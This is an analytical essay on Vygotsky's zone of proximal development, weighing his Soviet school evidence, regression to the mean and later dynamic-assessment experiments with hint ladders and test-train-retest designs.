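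That conclusion goes too far, because a forecast needs a regular connection between two things, not a resemblance. Caterpillars look nothing like butterflies, but anyone who has watched the change before can predict it. If children who make good use of help at six tend to be better at a different kind of reasoning at eight, then their assisted performance predicts that reasoning. The objection does undermine Vygotsky's rule that a child will do alone tomorrow what the child does with help today, since the rule holds only if the later ability is the same as the assisted one.

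It is also hard to predict from the rule when a child will be able to do a task alone. Poehner and Lantolf take an example from van der Veer and Valsiner's 1991 book, about a four-year-old with a mental age of four and a half who can solve tasks for seven-year-olds with help. Her zone is two and a half years, so at six and a half she should be able to do alone what she now does with help. Vygotsky's proviso was that conditions stay the same, which is a strong assumption for a growing child. People will go on teaching her, and by the age of five she may already be doing harder things with help than she could at four.

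### A boundary that no test can find

Valsiner had raised a further problem in 1985, in a passage that Valsiner and van der Veer quote. Suppose a grandmother teaches a child to read. Her success shows that reading was within the child's zone when she began, but not whether the child could also have learned from a parent or a teacher who used a different method. Nobody can find out now, because the child can already read. Each observation turns one part of the zone into an actual ability and leaves the rest unknown. Valsiner concluded that no one can ever establish the full extent of a child's zone.

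An examiner therefore learns more from a child's success in a helped session than from a failure. If the child solves a task with help, and has not simply copied the solution, the task was within the zone. If the child fails, another helper or another method might still have worked. The potential level that an examiner reports is therefore a minimum, and subtracting the actual level from it gives a minimum for the zone. When two children get the same help and one goes further, the examiner has learned that they respond differently to that help, but their full zones might still be equal.

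Trying different kinds of help on similar children would partly solve the problem, by showing what each method achieves on average, though not how a particular child would have done with a different method. A tester can also reduce the problem by using short tasks with many equivalent versions, so that a child who has learned one can try another method on the next. However, some learning will carry over between tasks, and nobody can do this with something as large as learning to read.

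Valsiner's argument matters less to a tester who only wants to predict a child's progress. If performance with one fixed set of hints predicts that progress, the tester does not need to know everything the child could do with help. But calling the result the child's potential would be misleading, because it measures only how the child responds to those hints.

### Attempts to escape the paradox

Veresov argues that the maturing functions, the "buds" of development, are not yet in the child at all, though he says most English-language researchers would place them there. He bases this on Vygotsky's idea that every higher function appears first between people. On this view, an examiner who works with a child is watching a new function in its earliest form. Nothing is hidden, so the observational half of the paradox disappears.

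This complicates testing, because if the function exists between two people, the examiner is observing a pair, and a different partner might produce a different function. Veresov even says that the potential level does not exist until the child begins to work with someone. This is hard to reconcile with his own comparison of tasks to a map, since a map shows a location that was there before anyone looked. His account also gives an examiner no way to predict which of the many things a child does with others will later become the child's own, so someone still has to wait to find out.

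Zaretsky leaves the zone where it is but gives it two boundaries. Unaided success ends at the lower one, and beyond the upper one the child can no longer take a meaningful part even in joint work. Zaretsky also gives the zone many dimensions. A pupil who learns to avoid a certain spelling mistake may also gain in attention, motivation or confidence, and Zaretsky takes this to be what Vygotsky meant when he wrote that one step in learning can represent a hundred steps in development.

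This deals with the complaint about copying, because the child's gain need not resemble the task that the adult helped with. But it makes the zone harder to test, because someone who looks for improvement in so many dimensions after a lesson will probably find it in one of them. In 2017, after first-year students in Moscow had worked on a spelling problem, their teacher asked what else might change in a person who had mastered it. They named 25 possible changes in five minutes, and by the end of the course each had listed a hundred. The exercise shows how easily people can think of such effects, but not how many of them occur. Valsiner's objection also applies to the upper boundary, since a child who cannot take part with one adult might manage it with another.

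This probably wouldn't trouble Zaretsky, because he regards the zone mainly as a tool for people who help children. A teacher can try something, see whether it works and change course, but a pedologist who had to choose a child's school needed a forecast before the teaching began.

Poehner and Lantolf offer the most useful reply for a tester. They propose tracking how much help a learner needs and treating a move from explicit help to slight hints as development that an observer can see as it happens. Their main example comes from a 1992 dissertation by Ali Aljaafreh, who helped three learners of English correct their own writing. He ranked his help in thirteen grades, from asking the learners to look for mistakes before the session to giving them examples of correct use. Some learners who had found no mistakes alone noticed one as soon as they sat down next to him, before he gave any hint.

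Aljaafreh then placed each learner on a scale from 1 to 5 for each point of grammar. At 1 the learner could not correct the mistake even with help, at 3 the learner needed explicit help, at 4 a slight hint was enough, and at 5 the learner still made the mistake but corrected it alone. One learner, N, averaged 2.6 for verb tenses and 4.3 for articles ("a" and "the"). His unaided use of both was poor, so an ordinary test might not have shown the difference. Poehner and Lantolf predict that he will master articles sooner.

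Grading the help is better than recording only whether it worked, because it lets an observer follow maturing before the learner succeeds unaided. The scores are not very steady, however. In the third week N got a 1 for one mistake in tense and a 4 for another. Chaiklin could also object that an adult's command of English articles is a particular skill and has nothing to do with the next age period.

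Poehner and Lantolf suggest that the zone has a reproductive part and a creative part, and they acknowledge that this goes beyond anything Vygotsky wrote. They describe Emma, an American student of Spanish, whose class first learned the usual rules for two past tenses and then read a story that breaks them. In her own story about a family dinner, she deliberately used the less expected tense to put the reader in the middle of the scene. She could not have done this without first learning the ordinary usage, so copying and creating can belong to the same process. But nobody had predicted from her earlier work with help what she would write, so the example does not help solve the problem of forecasting new abilities.

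A researcher could at least check the prediction about N by recording when he stopped making each kind of mistake. Poehner and Lantolf do not report whether he mastered articles first, and they leave verifying their proposal to future research.

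## Vygotsky's evidence from Soviet schools

Vygotsky's main evidence for the zone of proximal development is a set of comparisons between groups of schoolchildren, which he described in his December 1933 lecture. He concluded from them that the size of a child's zone matters more for progress at school than the child's IQ. Following children in this way could resolve much of the doubt about whether testing them with help reveals anything about their later development.

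Vygotsky's school studies are hard to evaluate. He gave his results as rankings, or as statements that some children were more alike than others. He did not say how many children took part, how the examiners helped them or how large the differences were, and he reported no statistical tests. He told his audience that presenting all the problems and results would take a whole book, but he died before writing it.

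### How IQs changed during schooling

Vygotsky said that researchers who retested pupils during their schooling had found that most children who started with a high IQ lost some of it, while those who started with a low one tended to gain and those in the middle stayed about where they were. Schools expected the children who arrived with a high IQ to develop best. He credited the finding, without quoting any figures, to Lewis Terman, who had adapted Binet's test for American use, the English psychologist Cyril Burt, and Pavel Blonsky, a pedologist in Moscow.

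Vygotsky then ranked his three groups of school entrants from first to third on several measures:

| IQ at school entry | Change in IQ | Absolute achievement | Relative achievement |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (above 110) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Medium (90 to 110) | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Low (70 to 90) | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Absolute achievement is how well a pupil meets the school's requirements, while relative achievement is how much the pupil has gained since the start. Vygotsky illustrated the difference with the example of an adult who joins a primary school class, does better than everyone else, and leaves a year later having learned nothing.

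Children with high IQs therefore did the best schoolwork while their IQs fell. Vygotsky concluded that their development was the weakest of the three groups, because school had slowed it down.

This conclusion depends on treating a change in IQ as a measure of development. IQ was then the ratio of mental age to chronological age, multiplied by 100. Between the ages of eight and twelve, a child who stays two years behind therefore rises from 75 to 83, while one who stays two years ahead falls from 125 to 117, although both gain four years of mental age. Vygotsky acknowledged that the high-IQ children might still be ahead in absolute terms, but without the figures it is impossible to tell whether they had gained more or less mental age than the others.

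### Relative achievement and the reading example

Vygotsky's example of relative achievement has a similar problem. One group of children starts school reading 20 words a minute and reads 30 after a year. Another group starts at 5 and reaches 15. Vygotsky counted these as a 1.5-fold gain and a threefold gain, so the slower readers came first in relative achievement. Yet both groups gained 10 words a minute, so they tie in absolute gain. To match the threefold gain, the faster readers would have had to reach 60 words a minute, a gain of 40.

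The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. If the slower readers had reached only 12 words a minute, they would have gained 7 words to the faster readers' 10, but their speed would still have grown 2.4 times. Dividing by the starting value favours children who start low. Children with low IQs probably started low in most subjects, so they could have ranked first in relative achievement for this reason alone. Vygotsky did not say how the researchers had calculated relative achievement.

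Both measures are valid. A multiple shows how much children have improved relative to their own starting point, while the number of words shows that the gap between the groups is still 15. A researcher could avoid choosing between them by comparing each child with others who started at the same speed. If most children who start at 5 words a minute reach 20, a child who reaches 15 has made poor progress by either measure. This comparison would have suited Vygotsky, who wanted to know why children who start at the same level later differ.

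The medium group's results are hard to explain whichever measure Vygotsky used. Its IQs held steady, but it came last in relative achievement. If low starters had an advantage, the group would have come in the middle. Vygotsky called these children the most complex and least investigated cases, and set them aside.

Vygotsky cared about relative achievement because it affected who went to a special school. When he studied pupils who constantly got failing marks, he found that some had learned little, but others had made average progress and a few a great deal. Some schools and pedological laboratories had therefore adopted a rule of transferring only pupils who persistently did badly in both absolute and relative terms. A pupil who was failing but still learning needed different conditions in the same school.

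The rule was sensible, because a failing mark shows that a child has not mastered the syllabus, but not whether the child is learning. Its outcome could depend, though, on how the school calculated progress. A very slow reader who went from 5 words a minute to 12 might look like a good learner if the school noted that the speed had more than doubled, but like a candidate for transfer if it counted a gain of only 7 words a minute.

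### Children with large and small zones

Vygotsky found pupils with high and low relative achievement in all three IQ groups, so IQ alone could not explain the difference. He proposed that the zone of proximal development accounted for it, and divided children into those with a zone of more than three years and those with a zone of less than two.

He asked his audience to imagine four pupils, one for each combination of IQ and zone:

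| | Zone above 3 years | Zone below 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| High IQ | Pupil 1 | Pupil 2 |
| Low IQ | Pupil 3 | Pupil 4 |

The two pupils in each row should develop alike if IQ governs progress, and the two in each column should if the zone does. Vygotsky reported that pupils in the same column resembled each other more, both in how their IQs changed and in their relative achievement. He concluded that the zone influenced these outcomes more than the actual level of development did.

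The design is good because it compares children with similar IQs and different zones, as Vygotsky's argument about maturing functions required. But he said only that the study was "carried out on a massive scale" and that he could have taken 40, 400 or even 4,000 pupils instead of four, without giving the actual number. He also didn't explain how he measured resemblance, or say whether the people who assessed the children's progress knew the size of their zones. That knowledge might have influenced their judgement.

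The comparison also depends on Vygotsky's cutoffs. Children with zones between two and three years belong to neither group, including an example from the same lecture, the eight-year-old who can do tasks for ten-year-olds with help. Leaving out the middle makes any measure look more powerful. Vygotsky also left out the children with medium IQs, which gave IQ a similar advantage, but he did not say how far apart the remaining children were on either measure. If most of the high IQs were just above 110 and most of the low ones just below 90, while the zones ranged from one year to four, the comparison would have favored the zone.

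The outcomes Vygotsky chose also favoured the zone. Changes in IQ and relative achievement both measure progress from a child's own starting point, and high-IQ children had already done poorly on them. For absolute achievement, his ranking put the IQ groups in the order that schools expected, and he reported no result for the zone. Yet he said that maturing functions mattered more for "school achievement" in general. From these results, a headteacher had no reason to replace IQ with the zone when predicting which entrants would do the best schoolwork, but had a better reason to do so when predicting which pupils would gain most, provided the unreported figures supported his claim.

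### Matching the child to the class

Vygotsky thought the match between a child and the class mattered even more than the zone of proximal development. His evidence came from a study he said he knew well, which compared literate and illiterate children. Some were in classes with children like themselves, and others were in classes of the opposite group. He said such mismatches were uncommon in Moscow and Leningrad but frequent in the provinces.

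Vygotsky again compared pupils with high and low IQs. Two pupils who were both in matching classes, or both in non-matching classes, made more similar progress than two pupils with similar IQs of whom only one was in a matching class. He said that these resemblances were even stronger than those between children with similar zones. Both kinds of mismatch held children back, though not equally. A literate child in a non-matching class could do almost nothing and still come top, while an illiterate child in one worked hard without catching up.

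The result is believable, but Vygotsky had not ruled out other causes. If most of the mismatched children lived in the provinces and most of the matched ones in the two big cities, the study may partly have compared provincial schools with city schools. A literate child whose class is learning the alphabet also has little to gain in reading, so low relative achievement in that subject is almost inevitable. A fall in the child's IQ would be more surprising, but Vygotsky gave no figures for it. The study also provides little evidence about the zone, because a researcher could sort the children without testing any of them with help.

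Vygotsky connected the two with a term from pedology, the "ideal mental age" of a class, which is the mental age at which a child copes best with its demands. Researchers could find it by testing the best pupils in each grade. He thought the relation between this age and the child's own level was the most important and sensitive measure pedologists had identified.

Vygotsky advised putting children in classes that were ahead of them by a distance equal to their zone. For a child with a mental age of eight, he said, the ideal mental age of the class should be ten. In Valsiner and van der Veer's terms, a pedologist who knew both the child's zone and the demands of the class could create the best conditions for learning by imitation. If two pupils had the same mental age, one who reached the twelve-year-old level with help would then need a more demanding class than one who reached only the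 nine-year-old level.

The definition and the advice are hard to reconcile. If children with a mental age of ten do best in a certain class, it is odd to say that the class offers the best conditions to a child with a mental age of eight. Vygotsky may have meant that children with the higher mental age do the best work there and those with the lower one gain the most, but he did not say so. The literacy study does not resolve this, because it compared matching classes with non-matching ones and did not test classes one, two or three years ahead of the child. He based the optimal distance on other studies, of individual pupils, which he admitted provided little statistical material.

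### The children who had used up their zone

Vygotsky used the zone of proximal development to explain why high IQs fell. He said that more than 70 per cent of the children who started school with a high IQ were no more gifted than the others but had grown up in better conditions. Russian children started school two years later than German children, so differences between homes had longer to affect them. One child's family had books, showed the child letters and read aloud, while another child had never seen a letter. Binet-type tests tested knowledge and skills that schools teach, so the first child scored higher.

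According to Vygotsky, children like the first child "ran through" their zone quickly, turning much of it into actual development before school began, so they arrived with little of it left. School then gave everyone similar conditions. These were better than before for the child from the poorer home and relatively worse for the privileged child, so over four years the two IQs moved closer together. Vygotsky said that about 57 per cent of children in his own data from two schools were of this kind.

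Vygotsky did not explain how the 57 per cent related to the 70. He may have been counting high-IQ children from favourable homes in one case and only those who also had small zones in the other, or comparing his own schools with someone else's. The reliability of the 57 per cent also depends on how many children it covered. If it stood for 17 children out of 30, the true share could lie between roughly 40 and 75 per cent, so such children might not be a majority. With 171 out of 300, it would probably lie between 51 and 63 per cent.

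The difference between the percentages also affects how much of the fall in IQ they can explain. Suppose that high-IQ children with small zones lose five IQ points at school and those with large zones gain five. The group's average then falls by two points if 70 per cent have small zones, but by only 0.7 of a point if 57 per cent do. A bare majority can still produce a noticeable fall, but only if the children with small zones lose many more points than the others gain.

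Vygotsky knew that an average can hide differences between groups of children. He compared the falling IQs to recovery from a cough. Most people with a cough recover within a week if they stay at home in October and November, when most of them have flu, but this is not true of patients in a tuberculosis hospital. Similarly, he thought high-IQ children tended to lose ground because most of them happened to have small zones of proximal development, not because high IQs fall as a general rule.

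Much of his explanation does not depend on the zone of proximal development. If a test score depends on knowing letters and numbers, children who learned them at home will have an advantage at eight and lose it once the school has taught everyone else. This is a good criticism of using the test to judge how gifted a child is. To show that the zone was also involved, Vygotsky needed to report that high-IQ children with large zones kept or raised their IQs.

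### Regression to the mean

Van der Veer (1990), in *Demystifying Vygotsky's concept of the zone of proximal development*, identifies regression to the mean as the pattern that Vygotsky was explaining. When two measurements correlate imperfectly, extreme scores on the first tend to be followed by less extreme scores on the second. If this accounts for all of the change in the IQs, the zone of proximal development isn't needed to explain it.

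An IQ score depends partly on things that change from one test to the next, such as lucky guesses, tiredness and the particular tasks. Among children who score 130, more have had good luck than bad, and most of them will not be as lucky again. The reverse holds for children who score 80. If the mean and the spread of scores stay the same, the average result to expect on a second test is:

expected retest = mean + r × (score − mean)

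Here r is the correlation between the two tests. Suppose the mean is 100 and r is 0.8. On the second test, children who first scored 130 will average 100 + 0.8 × 30 = 124, and children who first scored 80 will average 100 + 0.8 × (−20) = 84. Those who first scored 100 will average 100 again.

These invented figures reproduce all that Vygotsky reported about changes in IQ. The high scores fall, the low ones rise and the middle ones stay the same, and the high group remains well ahead. The calculation doesn't use school, home or the zone of proximal development. If the tests took place at eight and twelve, a child whose IQ fell from 130 to 124 gained about 4.5 years of mental age, while a child whose IQ rose from 80 to 84 gained about 3.7, yet Vygotsky's ranking would still put the first child's development last.

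Regression to the mean does not prove that Vygotsky was wrong about the causes. The formula takes the correlation between the two tests as given, and tests four years apart correlate imperfectly partly because children change. Some of that change may come from leaving a privileged home for an ordinary classroom. But many other causes, including luck on the day of the test, would produce the same pattern, so the pattern is not evidence for his explanation.

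Van der Veer also argues that this original use of the zone contradicts how Western writers now interpret it, and that it had unfortunate implications which conflicted with Vygotsky's other work. One conflict is that Vygotsky explained the falling IQs by treating the zone as a supply that a child can use up, whereas elsewhere, as Valsiner and van der Veer report, he held that teaching creates the zone. If teaching creates it, parents who read to a child and teach the alphabet should create new possibilities as fast as the child masters the old ones, and it is unclear why their child should arrive at school with so few left.

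### Data that would separate the explanations

A researcher could begin by testing the children twice within a few weeks of their starting school. If the high scores fell and the low ones rose almost as much between those tests as they later did over four years, luck would explain most of the change, because the school could hardly have evened out differences in the children's upbringing so quickly.

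The spread of scores among all the pupils would also help. In the formula's simplest case, the spread stays the same because, as some children move towards the middle, others replace them at the extremes. If school was bringing the children's scores closer together, as Vygotsky thought, the spread should have been narrower after four years.

Comparing children from different homes would be a better test, because regression to the mean and Vygotsky's explanation predict opposite results. Suppose that children from educated homes have an average IQ of 110, those from other homes average 90, and r is 0.8 within each group. Scores regress towards the average of the child's own group, so among children who score 130, those from educated homes should average 126 on the retest and those from other homes 122. Vygotsky's explanation implies that the children from educated homes will lose more, because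 they have already used up more of the zone.

The most direct test is whether children with small zones lose more IQ points than others who started with the same IQ. Vygotsky's comparison of large and small zones comes close to this, but luck can produce the result he reported. Suppose two eight-year-olds both score a mental age of eight, but Anna usually scores nine and had a bad day, while Boris usually scores seven and had a good one. With help, each can work one year above their usual level, so Anna reaches ten and Boris eight. Anna appears to have a zone of two years and Boris none. On the next ordinary test, Anna will probably score nine and Boris seven. The large zone will then seem to have predicted growth, although neither child has developed.

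A child who scores unluckily low on the unaided test will appear to have both a larger zone and greater progress, because the examiner subtracts that score to calculate the zone and also measures progress from it. Averaging several unaided tests before the session with help would remove most of the error, but Vygotsky mentioned no such precaution. With his original records, a researcher could at least see whether the difference between the groups was too large for this error to explain.

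### McCarthy's preschool children

Vygotsky's rule was that children will do alone tomorrow what they do with help today. As evidence, he relied on a comparison between children aged three to five and children aged five to seven, which he attributed to Dorothea McCarthy. He was referring to her 1930 monograph, *The Language Development of the Preschool Child*.

Later descriptions of McCarthy's research do not resemble Vygotsky's summary of it. Carroll (1939) reports recording children's speech in the same "controlled situation" that McCarthy had used and calculating the average number of words in a response. The averages rose from 2.35 at age two and a half to 4.33 at four and a half, and Carroll treated them as comparable with McCarthy's. Cherry (1975), in *Sex Differences in Child Speech*, discusses McCarthy's study in a review of research on the spontaneous speech of preschool children.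 A study of the length of children's utterances would not normally show which tasks they can do only with help.

The Ukrainian researchers Lokhvytska, Levinets and Bondarevska (2026) repeat Vygotsky's account of McCarthy's findings in *Guidelines for the Prospects of Preschool Personality Development*, and present her as a founder of the idea behind the zone. They attribute both groups of abilities to her monograph but cite no page. Their wording is very close to Vygotsky's and includes the same condition that the child's circumstances stay stable. They say they supplied the labels "real" and "prospective" development themselves. Their summary of her findings on speech compares children of eighteen months with children of four and a half years. If the 1930 study covered the same ages, it included none of the five-to-seven-year-olds on whom Vygotsky's claim depends.

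Vygotsky may have been drawing on another part of McCarthy's work, or on someone else's account of it. Until someone finds the comparison in her own writing, her study should not count as support for his rule.

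## Experiments that build help into the test

Vygotsky left no usable record of how his examiners helped the children or how much the children gained. Since the 1960s, other psychologists have run experiments that record both. They call their methods dynamic assessment, a term for any test that includes teaching or hints and records how the person responds.

Some of these methods did not come from Vygotsky. Murphy's *Dynamic assessment precursors* (2008) lists several earlier sources, including DeWeerdt, who wrote in 1927 about measuring schoolchildren's capacity to improve. Reuven Feuerstein, whom Murphy credits with most of the later revival, was a student of the neuropsychologist André Rey. These other origins help explain why each method keeps only part of what Vygotsky proposed.

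### Test, coach and retest

Milton Budoff, an American psychologist, used the simplest design. A child takes a reasoning test alone, an adult teaches the child how to approach that kind of problem, and the child then takes the same test or an equivalent one alone. The examiner looks at the second score or the difference between the two. Budoff tried this with pupils whom schools had classed as mentally retarded, hoping to find those who could do much better after the teaching.

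Budoff's design keeps Vygotsky's two sessions and his subtraction of the first score from the second. But the child takes the second test alone, so the score measures what the child has learned from the coaching, not what the child can do with help. A child who solves hard problems with an adult, but can't solve them alone an hour later, has a large zone of proximal development in Vygotsky's sense and shows no gain on Budoff's test.

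Zbainos and Tziona (2019), in *Investigating Primary School Children's Creative Potential Through Dynamic Assessment*, used this design with 90 Greek pupils, who first took a drawing test of creativity. An adult then spent two sessions of about 20 minutes with each of 37 children, asking them to name their drawings, sort them into groups and think of others they could make. The other 53 children had no sessions. The children then took an equivalent form of the test. The coached group's average rose from 10.51 to 14.19, and the control group's from 10.23 to 10.45.

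The difference is much too large to be due to chance, but the coaching may not account for all of it. According to the abstract, the researchers divided the children at random, but the coached children all came from one school and the control group from another nearby. Sixth-graders made up 46 per cent of the coached group and 19 per cent of the control group. The adult also asked the children how they could make as many different drawings as possible, so some of them may just have learned what earns a high score. Their first scores would then have understated what they could do, as Vygotsky would expect, but the reason would have little to do with maturing functions.

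### Open-ended mediation

Feuerstein gave the examiner much more freedom. In *The Learning Potential Assessment Device*, Feuerstein, Falik and Feuerstein (2023) describe a battery of tests during which the examiner looks for the source of each difficulty and tries to correct it on the spot. They call this help "mediation". The examiner has a list of "deficient cognitive functions", grouped by whether they affect how a person takes in a problem, works on it or communicates the answer. For example, a child who looks at a pattern hastily and misses half of it may still reason well about the other half. The examiner would help the child look more carefully, then offer another problem to find out whether the improvement lasts.

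Mediation is supposed to help with later tasks as well as the current one. In an example from Feuerstein and his colleagues, a person has to complete a pattern that varies in colour and shape, and describes the answer as "green and black lines". The examiner leads the person to use the words "colour" and "shape", because later problems will have different colours and shapes. Feuerstein and his colleagues say this separates mediation from coaching, which they regard as tied to one task.

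This design is the closest of all to the doctor in Vygotsky's comparison, who looks for the cause of a cough instead of just naming it. It also keeps the collaboration between child and adult, but it drops the numerical measure. Feuerstein and colleagues reject both prediction and comparison with norms as goals, whereas Vygotsky wanted a forecast that would help schools place children. Feuerstein's group replaced "Potential" in the name of their battery with "Propensity" because they thought "Potential" suggested a fixed quantity.

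### A ladder of hints

Ann Brown, Joseph Campione and Roberta Ferrara, also working in the United States, gave every child the same hints in the same order. When a child failed a problem, the examiner read out a general hint, followed by more explicit ones if needed. The last hint more or less gave the solution away. The child went on to similar problems and then to transfer problems, which changed the rule slightly or added to it. According to Swanson and Howard, in *Children with Reading Disabilities* (2005), Campione and Brown counted the hints a child needed and took a low count as a sign that the child was more modifiable.

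Suppose that Mina, who is nine, has to continue the series 2, 5, 4, 7, 6, 9. She answers 10, because the numbers seem to be going up. The examiner has five hints:

1. The examiner asks her to look at all the numbers again. She still says 10.
2. The examiner asks whether the numbers go up every time. She sees that they don't, but cannot say what comes next.
3. The examiner asks what happens between 2 and 5, and then between 5 and 4. "Up three, down one," she says, and then adds three to 9 and answers 12.
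4. The examiner explains that the two steps take turns. Mina answers 8, which is right.
5. The examiner would have worked through the whole solution, but Mina no longer needs this.

She then goes on to four more problems.

| Problem | Rule | Hints needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 4, 7, 6, 9, ? | add 3, subtract 1 | 4 |
| 10, 13, 12, 15, 14, 17, ? | add 3, subtract 1 | 2 |
| 21, 24, 23, 26, 25, 28, ? | add 3, subtract 1 | 0 |
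| 3, 8, 6, 11, 9, 14, ? | add 5, subtract 2 | 1 |
| 1, 5, 4, 6, 10, 9, 11, ? | add 4, subtract 1, add 2 | 3 |

An ordinary test would have recorded only that her first answer was wrong. The ladder shows that she learned the rule within three problems and could adapt it to new amounts with one hint, but needed more help when the cycle had three steps. Copying the examiner's first solution would not have been enough to solve the fourth problem. Transfer problems therefore supply the check for understanding missing from Vygotsky's account of his two children.

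Mina's total of ten hints is less informative than the table, because another child could also reach ten by needing two hints on every problem, without learning anything. Swanson and Howard report a related objection by Susan Embretson, an American specialist in the theory of tests, who suggested that counting hints merely gives a better estimate of the ability a child started with. Her suggestion fits the first problem, where a child who has almost seen the rule will need fewer hints than one who has no idea. It explains Mina's improvement over the next two problems less well.

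Like Vygotsky, Brown and her colleagues studied what a child does while getting help, and they made the amount of help measurable. But their examiners could not choose the help that suited the child. If Mina had misread a number, the four hints about the rule would not have addressed her mistake, but the examiner would still have counted them.

### A hint ladder with transfer problems

Fabio, Towey and Caprì (2022), in *Static and Dynamic Assessment of Intelligence in ADHD Subtypes*, used a ladder of five hints with Italian schoolchildren aged eight to ten. Thirty-four had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and 27 typically developing children served as a comparison group. Each child worked through seven learning problems, such as completing a series of letters or numbers, and then seven transfer problems that used the same rules plus a new one. A child got 5 points for solving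 a problem with one hint, 4 with two, and so on down to 1 with five. Converted back into hints, the averages look like this:

| Group | Children | Hints per learning problem | Hints per transfer problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typically developing | 27 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| ADHD, mainly inattentive | 12 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| ADHD, mainly hyperactive | 10 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| ADHD, combined | 12 | 3.1 | 2.6 |

The groups did not differ reliably on the learning problems (p = 0.195), but they did on the transfer problems (p = 0.004). The inattentive children needed about as much help as before, while most of the others needed less, which suggests that the others had carried more over from the learning problems. The transfer problems may just have been easier, though, and the experiment can't rule this out because no child did them without doing the learning problems first.

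Fabio and colleagues conclude that children with the combined type have an especially wide zone of proximal development. They sorted the children into low, medium and high bands on an IQ test and again on the hint test. Of the 12 combined-type children, 8 scored one band higher on the hint test, compared with 7 of the 27 typically developing children. However, the combined group's average on the hint test was 44.0, below the typical group's 48.7. A child who moves up a band has placed higher on the hint test than on the IQ test, but can still need more help than other children. With only 12 children in the combined group, a few scores near the edge of a band could also change the result.

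### Learning tests and altered conditions

Jürgen Guthke, a psychologist in Leipzig, wanted tests that included learning but were as standardised as any IQ test. In his longer version, every child takes the same first test, gets the same training and takes the same second test. In the shorter one, children get their training as fixed feedback and hints within a single session. Testers can compare a child's result with norms from other children who had the same help.

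Guthke kept the part of Vygotsky's proposal that mattered to pedologists, a result they could use to compare pupils. He lost most of the collaboration, because a tester following a standard training programme cannot follow up a child's unexpected remark. Elliott, Resing and Beckmann (2018) describe a similar divide in the field today in *Dynamic assessment*. Researchers in what they call dynamic testing mainly want to improve the test, while practitioners of dynamic assessment mainly want to decide how to help the child afterwards. Elliott recalls asking a leading researcher how teachers could use his tests, and the researcher replied that this was no concern of a research psychologist.

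From the 1970s, Jerry Carlson and Karl Heinz Wiedl gave children ordinary reasoning problems under different conditions, with no training session. This method is known as testing the limits. Some children worked in the usual silence. Others had to describe the problem and explain their choice aloud, or heard from the examiner why an answer was right or wrong. If the children who talk do better, the usual test probably underestimates what they can already do.

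Carlson and Wiedl's method supports Vygotsky's complaint that the ordinary test is incomplete. But it leaves out his idea of a maturing function, because an ability that appears as soon as a child talks aloud may well be fully developed already. One awkward explanation for Vygotsky's own results was that help had revealed abilities the children already had, and Carlson and Wiedl's method is a good way to look for such abilities.

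### How much of the gain comes from the help

A retest gives people a second try at unfamiliar problems, so they may improve even if nobody teaches them anything. To separate the effects of practice and help, researchers need a group that practises without help. *Dynamic Testing in a Heterogeneous Clinical Sample* (Hendriks, Vogelaar and colleagues, 2025) included such a group in an experiment with 40 adult psychiatric patients in the Netherlands.

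The patients solved geometric analogies on a computer. They saw how one figure changed into a second, and had to change a third in the same way by turning, mirroring, halving or resizing its shapes. Everyone did ten problems at the start and ten at the end. In between, one randomly chosen group did six more with up to four hints per problem, ranging from a general reminder to a step-by-step demonstration. A second group did the same six problems without help, and a third did none.

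| Group | Patients | First test | Second test | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training with hints | 14 | 3.07 | 6.64 | 3.57 |
| Practice only | 15 | 3.40 | 6.00 | 2.60 |
| Neither | 11 | 4.73 | 6.91 | 2.18 |

Patients given hints gained 3.57 points, but the hints can't be credited with the whole gain, because patients who practised alone gained nearly three-quarters as much. The differences between the three groups' gains were not significant (p = 0.281). However, an experiment this small could easily have missed a real benefit of one problem in ten, so it does not show that the hints were useless.

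Hendriks and her colleagues nevertheless saw an indication that the training had worked, because the correlation between the two tests was 0.61 in the training group and 0.88 in the practice group. The one-sided p value for this difference was 0.055, and a two-sided test would give about 0.11. Comparing correlations also doesn't show whether training raises scores. It helps to answer the question Vygotsky argued over with Köhler's co-worker, which was whether help benefits everyone equally. If help adds the same amount to everyone's score, people stay in the same order and the correlation remains high. Vygotsky would predict a lower correlation after training. The evidence here is weak, though, and in the Greek experiment the coached children had the higher correlation (0.63 against 0.47).

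The experiment also showed problems with a fixed ladder of hints. The program could not reliably tell some shapes apart and gave six of the 14 trained patients too many hints, so Hendriks and colleagues had to discard the hint counts. Some patients had trouble with the mouse or forgot what the buttons did, and the test sometimes took two and a half hours.

In 2001, Swanson and Lussier combined 170 effect sizes from 30 published studies. An effect size expresses a difference in standard deviations, so researchers can compare results from tests with different scales. The gain depended most on the kind of help. Teaching general strategies produced the largest effects, scaffolding the next largest and coaching the smallest. Effects were also larger on visual and spatial tasks than on verbal ones.

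The kind of child did not predict the size of the gain once Swanson and Lussier had taken the other factors into account, although the effects had at first looked larger for underachievers and smaller for children with learning disabilities. Their result strengthens an earlier worry about Vygotsky's measure, that the size of a child's zone depends partly on how the examiner helped. Two psychologists who report that a child "gained one standard deviation with help" may be describing quite different achievements if one taught a strategy for spatial puzzles and the other coached the child in vocabulary.

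*Dynamic Assessment in L2 Settings*, a preprint of October 2025, reports that dynamic assessment in foreign-language teaching had an average effect of 1.07 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.82 to 1.32. If scores follow a bell curve, the average learner who had dynamic assessment did better than about 86 per cent of those who did not. But 95 per cent of similar future studies are expected to find effects between 0.03 and 2.10, so the benefit could be almost nothing or very large. The average also shows only that the help was good teaching. It doesn't show that learners with equal scores respond differently to help, as Vygotsky claimed, because the average could be just as large if everyone gained the same amount.

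### What remains when the hints stop

Swanson and Howard checked how much of an improvement remained without hints. They gave 70 children, some skilled readers and others with various reading difficulties, two tasks that required remembering material while answering a question about it. In one task, the child heard a list of rhyming words, such as "car, star, bar, far", and had to repeat it in order. If the child made a mistake, the examiner repeated the last word, then the first, then the middle ones, and finally the whole list, but could skip early hints that did not fit the mistake. Later in the same session, the child tried the hardest list again without hints.

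Without help, the children averaged level 2.25 on the rhyming task. They averaged 3.21 with hints and 2.70 after the hints stopped, so they kept about half of the improvement. The skilled readers kept roughly 70 per cent of theirs. A group the researchers classed as poor readers rose from 2.00 to 2.78 with hints and fell back to 2.07 after the hints stopped, keeping almost none of the improvement.

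The scores with hints were bound to look good because the examiner gave hints only after a child had failed, so hints could raise a score but never lower it, and the last hint contained the complete answer. Repeating a list right after hearing it for the second time shows very little about a maturing function. The final score is more convincing, but the experiment had no group that heard the lists again without hints, so some of the lasting improvement may have come from practice.

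### Why gain scores are fragile

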